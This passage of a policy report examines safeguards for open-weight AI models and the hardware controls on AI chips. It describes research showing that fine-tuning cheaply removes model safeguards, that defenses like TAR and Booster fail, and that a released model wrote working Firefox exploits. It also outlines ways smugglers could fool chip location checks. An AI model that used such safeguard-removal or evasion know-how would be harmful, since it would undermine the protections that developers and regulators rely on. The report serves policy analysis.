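Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. In August 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a method called TAR. During training, the developer simulates attempts to undo the safeguard, then adjusts the weights so that those attempts work less well.

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that common ways of evaluating such safeguards can make them look more durable than they are. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Qi's team and another group found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated skills. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was delicate and needed a lot of computing power.

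Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026. A published TAR model did somewhat better than the undefended original, lowering the worst score for harmful answers by 0.12. But its score on the general knowledge test fell from about 45% to 18%, partly because it stopped giving answers in the requested format. The team then applied seven defenses, including TAR, to three models, and none of the defenses withstood a full-strength attack.

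Some defenses did help against a much weaker attack. One, called Booster, reduced a tampered model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, although it did much less for another model. Such training could therefore protect a business from accidentally weakening a model's safeguards. But a law that demanded resistance to determined attackers would require something nobody has yet built.

Other researchers are trying to concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during pretraining, so that the developer can remove it before release. The developer could keep the complete version on its own servers for trusted users. So far this has worked only in small models.

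### A separate classifier

A developer can ship a model with a classifier that checks each request and answer and blocks the harmful ones. The nudity filter that Britain wants on children's phones works in much the same way. Apple and Google can stop a child from removing that filter, but someone who has downloaded a model can run it without the classifier.

Tse and colleagues point out that the classifier can still prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers a starting point for their own products. A legal requirement to include one would be a small burden on developers, but it would mostly protect people who wanted the protection.

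### Testing before release

Users can remove the other safeguards but not a safety test, because it happens before they get the model. The test protects people only if the developer or a regulator acts on the result.

The developer of an open model has to test what the model could do after someone alters it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that most technical reports on leading open-weight models include no tampering tests. They knew of only one exception that included adversarial fine-tuning before release, OpenAI's gpt-oss. They add that an attack can take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the developer could cheaply run the same attack before release. A full evaluation would cost much more, because experts have to judge how dangerous the altered model is.

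Developers who test a model also need a standard for deciding whether to release it. One option is marginal risk, the danger the model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. By this standard, a model that only matches one already available adds little risk. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up across many releases, even if each looks acceptable by itself. They recommend stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can still respond after launch.

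A developer can also release a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested it first, then other users got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders a head start but did not make the model harmless. Software developers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to write working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

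### Who the law holds responsible

The EU puts most of the duty on developers. Tse and colleagues explain that the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must meet the requirements of the AI Act's code of practice even if it releases the model under an open license. The provider must evaluate the model, test it against attackers, track and report serious incidents, and keep it secure. Some of these duties suit open-weight models poorly. A developer can hardly track incidents on computers it cannot monitor, and guarding the weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them.

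Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the safeguards from a very capable model could arguably meet that test. The rule is practical to enforce against a company that sells the altered model under its own name, but much less so against a person who uploads it anonymously.

The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals before Congress on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety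 standards. An earlier version, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), scaled its requirements to the developer's size.

The power to block a release would work well for open weights, since the government would act while the developer still had the only copy. An emergency order after release could shut down a hosted service but not the copies on people's computers. The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If someone else had altered the model, a court would have to decide whether the original developer was still liable. Tse and colleagues describe responsibility for altered models as unsettled.

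Rules can also apply to the sites that host models. California already makes download sites responsible for rules on marking AI-generated content, and Tse and colleagues suggest that sites and hosting companies could check customers' identities and monitor use. But people often upload altered copies without the original's restrictions on use, and a site that removes one copy cannot remove those held elsewhere.

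A device maker could stop users from removing a safeguard from a model that it builds into a locked phone, just as it could enforce a nudity filter. It cannot do this for a model that someone downloads to an ordinary computer, and checks built into the chips raise separate problems. Laws can also bind users directly. For example, breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not an AI model helped, but the police usually learn of it only after the damage is done.

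### The case for mandates and the case against

Supporters of mandates argue first that nobody can recall an open model once it is released. The UK AI Security Institute calls the growing hacking ability of open models a "persistent and irreversible" risk, The Decoder reports. The victims of misuse are often people who never downloaded the model, such as the users of a browser that someone attacks with it. By contrast, a driver who disconnected a seat-belt interlock mostly endangered himself.

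Voluntary restraint also puts a developer at a disadvantage. Moonshot's cuts made K3.1 Pro score lower than DeepSeek's model on the hacking test, so a customer who wanted a model for legitimate security work might choose DeepSeek's. A rule that applied to all developers would remove that disadvantage.

Opponents answer that restraint by one developer changes little if a comparable model is already available, and that defenders also need capable open models to inspect old or confidential software without sending it to an outside company. This is a good argument against restricting a model that is less capable than those already published, but it is weaker for a model that would surpass them. If every developer can justify a release by pointing to the previous one, no release will ever seem dangerous.

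Opponents also object that removable safeguards burden only people who comply, such as a security researcher who has to put up with refusals that a criminal would remove. Supporters can reply that many would-be criminals lack the skill to remove them, but those criminals can use an altered copy once someone else publishes one. Supporters have a stronger case for filtering rare and dangerous knowledge out of the training data, because an attacker would have to find that knowledge before teaching it to the model.

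Enforcing these safeguards could raise the same problems as phone scanners. No one can tell from the outside whether the owner of an offline computer has altered the model on it, so a government would have to inspect private machines to check. Supporters can avoid this by placing the duty on developers before release, which requires no monitoring of users. This is a convincing solution, but it means accepting that the law cannot keep a safeguard in place after the model is downloaded.

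The objection about foreign developers is harder to answer. Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek are all Chinese, and an American or European rule that only domestic companies obeyed could push users toward their models. A government can penalize a foreign company operating in its territory, but it cannot easily stop people from copying a file that is already on the internet. Supporters can point out that Moonshot and Z.AI took their own precautions, and that China may add legal ones. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that search for software flaws, AsiaOne reports. The proposal's effect on open models would depend on whether publishing weights counts as an export.

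The evidence best supports duties that apply before release and fall on the few developers whose models would be more capable than those people can already download. Tse and colleagues propose scaling testing to a model's capability. A release that surpassed the best closed models would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matched them would need standard evaluations, and one well below them would need only simple checks.

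## Location checks and locks in AI chips

Some researchers propose moving controls from the model to the chip, because users can alter a downloaded model but still need hardware to run it, and they can't copy a chip like a file. The largest open models need data-center chips, which typically cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Nvidia designs most of these chips, so a government could impose controls on most large AI computers through a handful of companies.

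The American government has a more immediate reason to want controls in chips. It restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

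### Estimating location from delay

A chip in a data center can't easily use satellite positioning, because the signals are too weak to get through the walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The leading alternative measures how quickly the chip responds to a message.

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in, then sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered and measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

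Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 8 milliseconds from a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The signal had to travel both ways, so each direction took at most 4 milliseconds on average. Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip is at most 1,200 kilometers away. Light in optical fiber covers only about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a more realistic limit is 800 kilometers. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland.

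| Round-trip time | Limit at the speed of light | Limit through optical fiber | Does the reply rule out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | Yes |
| 8 ms | 1,200 km | 800 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | No |

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network or an indirect route also adds delay. Combining estimates from several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

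Adding delay only makes a chip look farther away, so a smuggler who wants a chip in China to appear to be in Malaysia has to shorten the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, but a server that assumes ordinary internet speeds to get a tighter location estimate could be fooled by an unusually fast private line. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also warn that an attacker could take over a landmark server. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer the server from a different computer in Malaysia.

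Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version has worked on Nvidia's H100 chip. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and they think the system could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years. It also warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak, in which case a secure system could require new chips.

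The check works only when a chip is running and connected, so it cannot track a chip during shipping or storage, and it cannot stop a smuggled chip from working. If a chip never responds, that is a lead, provided someone has recorded who is supposed to have it. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University policy center CSET, concludes that such checks would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET recommends combining them with physical inspections.

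Inspections have weaknesses too. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. A dummy could not have signed a landmark server's message, so each method can catch some evasion that the other misses. Neither would catch a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

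### Attestation and expiring licenses

A chip can also use its secret key to prove what software it is running, a process called attestation. When the chip starts, a protected component computes a hash of the firmware and signs it. A remote computer then checks the hash against a list of approved versions. Nvidia's recent data-center chips can do this, so cloud customers can check that nobody has tampered with a chip they rent.

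Proving that a chip is running a model with its safeguards intact is much harder. A hash of the model's weights would reveal any change, but businesses also change the weights when they adapt a model for their own work. A rule that accepted only approved hashes would require someone to approve every adaptation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes among its unsolved questions whether a chip's secure components can reliably attest to the data it is processing, and how to keep those components from enabling unnecessarily broad surveillance.

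An expiring license would go further by making the chip stop working. The issuer, which could be the chipmaker or a government, would sign a license that let one particular chip run until a certain date or for a certain number of calculations. The chip would check the signature, track its use, and slow down or stop when the license ran out. A smuggled chip would eventually become useless because the issuer would refuse to renew its license. This would require a clock or counter that the chip's owner could not reset.

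Expiring licenses that governments control are still a research proposal, as are chips that check whether a model's safeguards are intact. Researchers have also proposed more private location checks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor that would measure its own distance from a landmark server and reveal only that it was in an allowed area.

### The Chip Security Act

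Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His version would require location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if someone diverted or tampered with a chip.

Later versions gave companies more options and more time. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, listed delay-based checks as one acceptable method, alongside periodic audits and certifications by American companies that control their own chips. An August amendment extended the deadline to one year.

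The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed its tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Huizenga, one of the bill's leading House supporters, said it had benefited from industry feedback. Rehman (2026), a self-described legal novice, sensibly objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced, which could give a smuggler time to prepare.

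In December the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defense package, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on December 3 Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the bill to the package. The bill would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. It was not yet law on December 4.

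### Nvidia's dispute with China and its change of course

The bill caused trouble for Nvidia long before any vote. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking chips and a claim that the technology to locate them and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

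On August 5 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a broader rejection under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. He also rejected the comparison with tools for finding or erasing a lost phone, because those are optional software that the user controls. California's anti-theft law supports his distinction, since it let owners turn the lock off.

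The summons is weak evidence of a security flaw because China had other reasons to object, including its wish to promote domestic chips. It does show that an American proposal can reduce trust in an American company abroad before anyone builds the mechanism.

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced optional software that lets data-center customers track their own chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (2025) reported that the software had no kill switch. Nvidia made the service, called Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free in May 2026.

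Nvidia was more positive in private about tracking than it was in public. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a November MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

On November 30, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence would become mandatory for some customers. Cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips will have to use it, and the Commerce Department will be able to audit the results, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia says the software already runs on more than 100,000 data-center chips, a small share of the millions it has sold.

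Software that only reports a location is consistent with Nvidia's promise not to build a kill switch. But customers could decline the feature in December 2025, and within a year it was required for some of them, without a new law. An assurance that software is optional therefore gives customers little protection if the supplier can change its terms.

### Privacy, security and the danger of a lock

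In response to the privacy objection, supporters of location checks say that a delay gives only a rough distance and does not expose the data a chip is processing. That is generally true, although *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that a landmark server very close to the chip could locate it precisely. CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

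The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Commerce Department therefore could not use the act to demand a lock, but a chipmaker could still add one and a later Congress could require one.

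The lobbyist Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk*, argues that even tracking would create new vulnerabilities and impose major costs on trusted American companies. He would rather the government vet customers better and watch resellers more closely. The security objection is fairly weak against a check that only measures delay, because chipmakers already write and sign their chips' firmware and would gain little new power, although any added code can contain flaws.

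The objection is much stronger against a remote lock. Anyone who stole the key that signs licenses could keep smuggled chips running, and anyone who took control of the licensing system could refuse renewals and shut down lawful data centers. Even an ordinary outage could stop chips if it lasted long enough. The issuer could reduce these risks by splitting the key among several organizations and making licenses last for months, but the longer licenses would also let smuggled chips keep working for months.

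Technical precautions also cannot settle who should have the power to shut down a chip. A hospital in another country that bought its chips legally would depend on the American government's continued permission to use them. If relations worsened, Washington could use an anti-smuggling tool to pressure an ally. Critics see the same danger of scope creep in phone scanners, and it gives foreign buyers a reason to choose chips from elsewhere. Supporters of location checks argue that the checks would instead increase sales, because officials could safely approve more exports if they could verify where chips go. That argument is plausible for a check that only reports location, but a lock would undermine it.

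### Data-center chips, phones and laptops

Data-center chips are bought mostly by companies, research institutions and governments. Some buy directly from Nvidia, while others go through server makers such as Dell or through distributors and resellers. The industry sells millions of these chips a year, compared with more than a billion phones and over 200 million personal computers. A data-center chip sits in a building, so tracking it doesn't track a person the way tracking a phone does. This helps explain why most of the opposition has come from the industry and China rather than the general public.

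The Chip Security Act does not reach ordinary phones and laptops. As introduced, the bill covered high-performance chips in two American export-control categories, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. But in 2023 the same controls covered the RTX 4090, an Nvidia graphics card for gaming computers, so exports of the most powerful gaming cards could fall under the act unless lawmakers or the Commerce Department exclude them. The duty applies to exports, so it would not cover a card sold to a gamer in the United States.

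Phones already have much of the technology that a chip mandate would need. Their processors can attest to the software they are running, and some banking apps check this attestation before they open. Many phones also have anti-theft locks. None of the main chip proposals would use these features to control AI models on consumer devices. Controls limited to data-center chips would miss the smaller models that people run on laptops, but extending them to laptops would put a government-mandated lock on hundreds of millions of personal computers, including those of people who never run an AI model.
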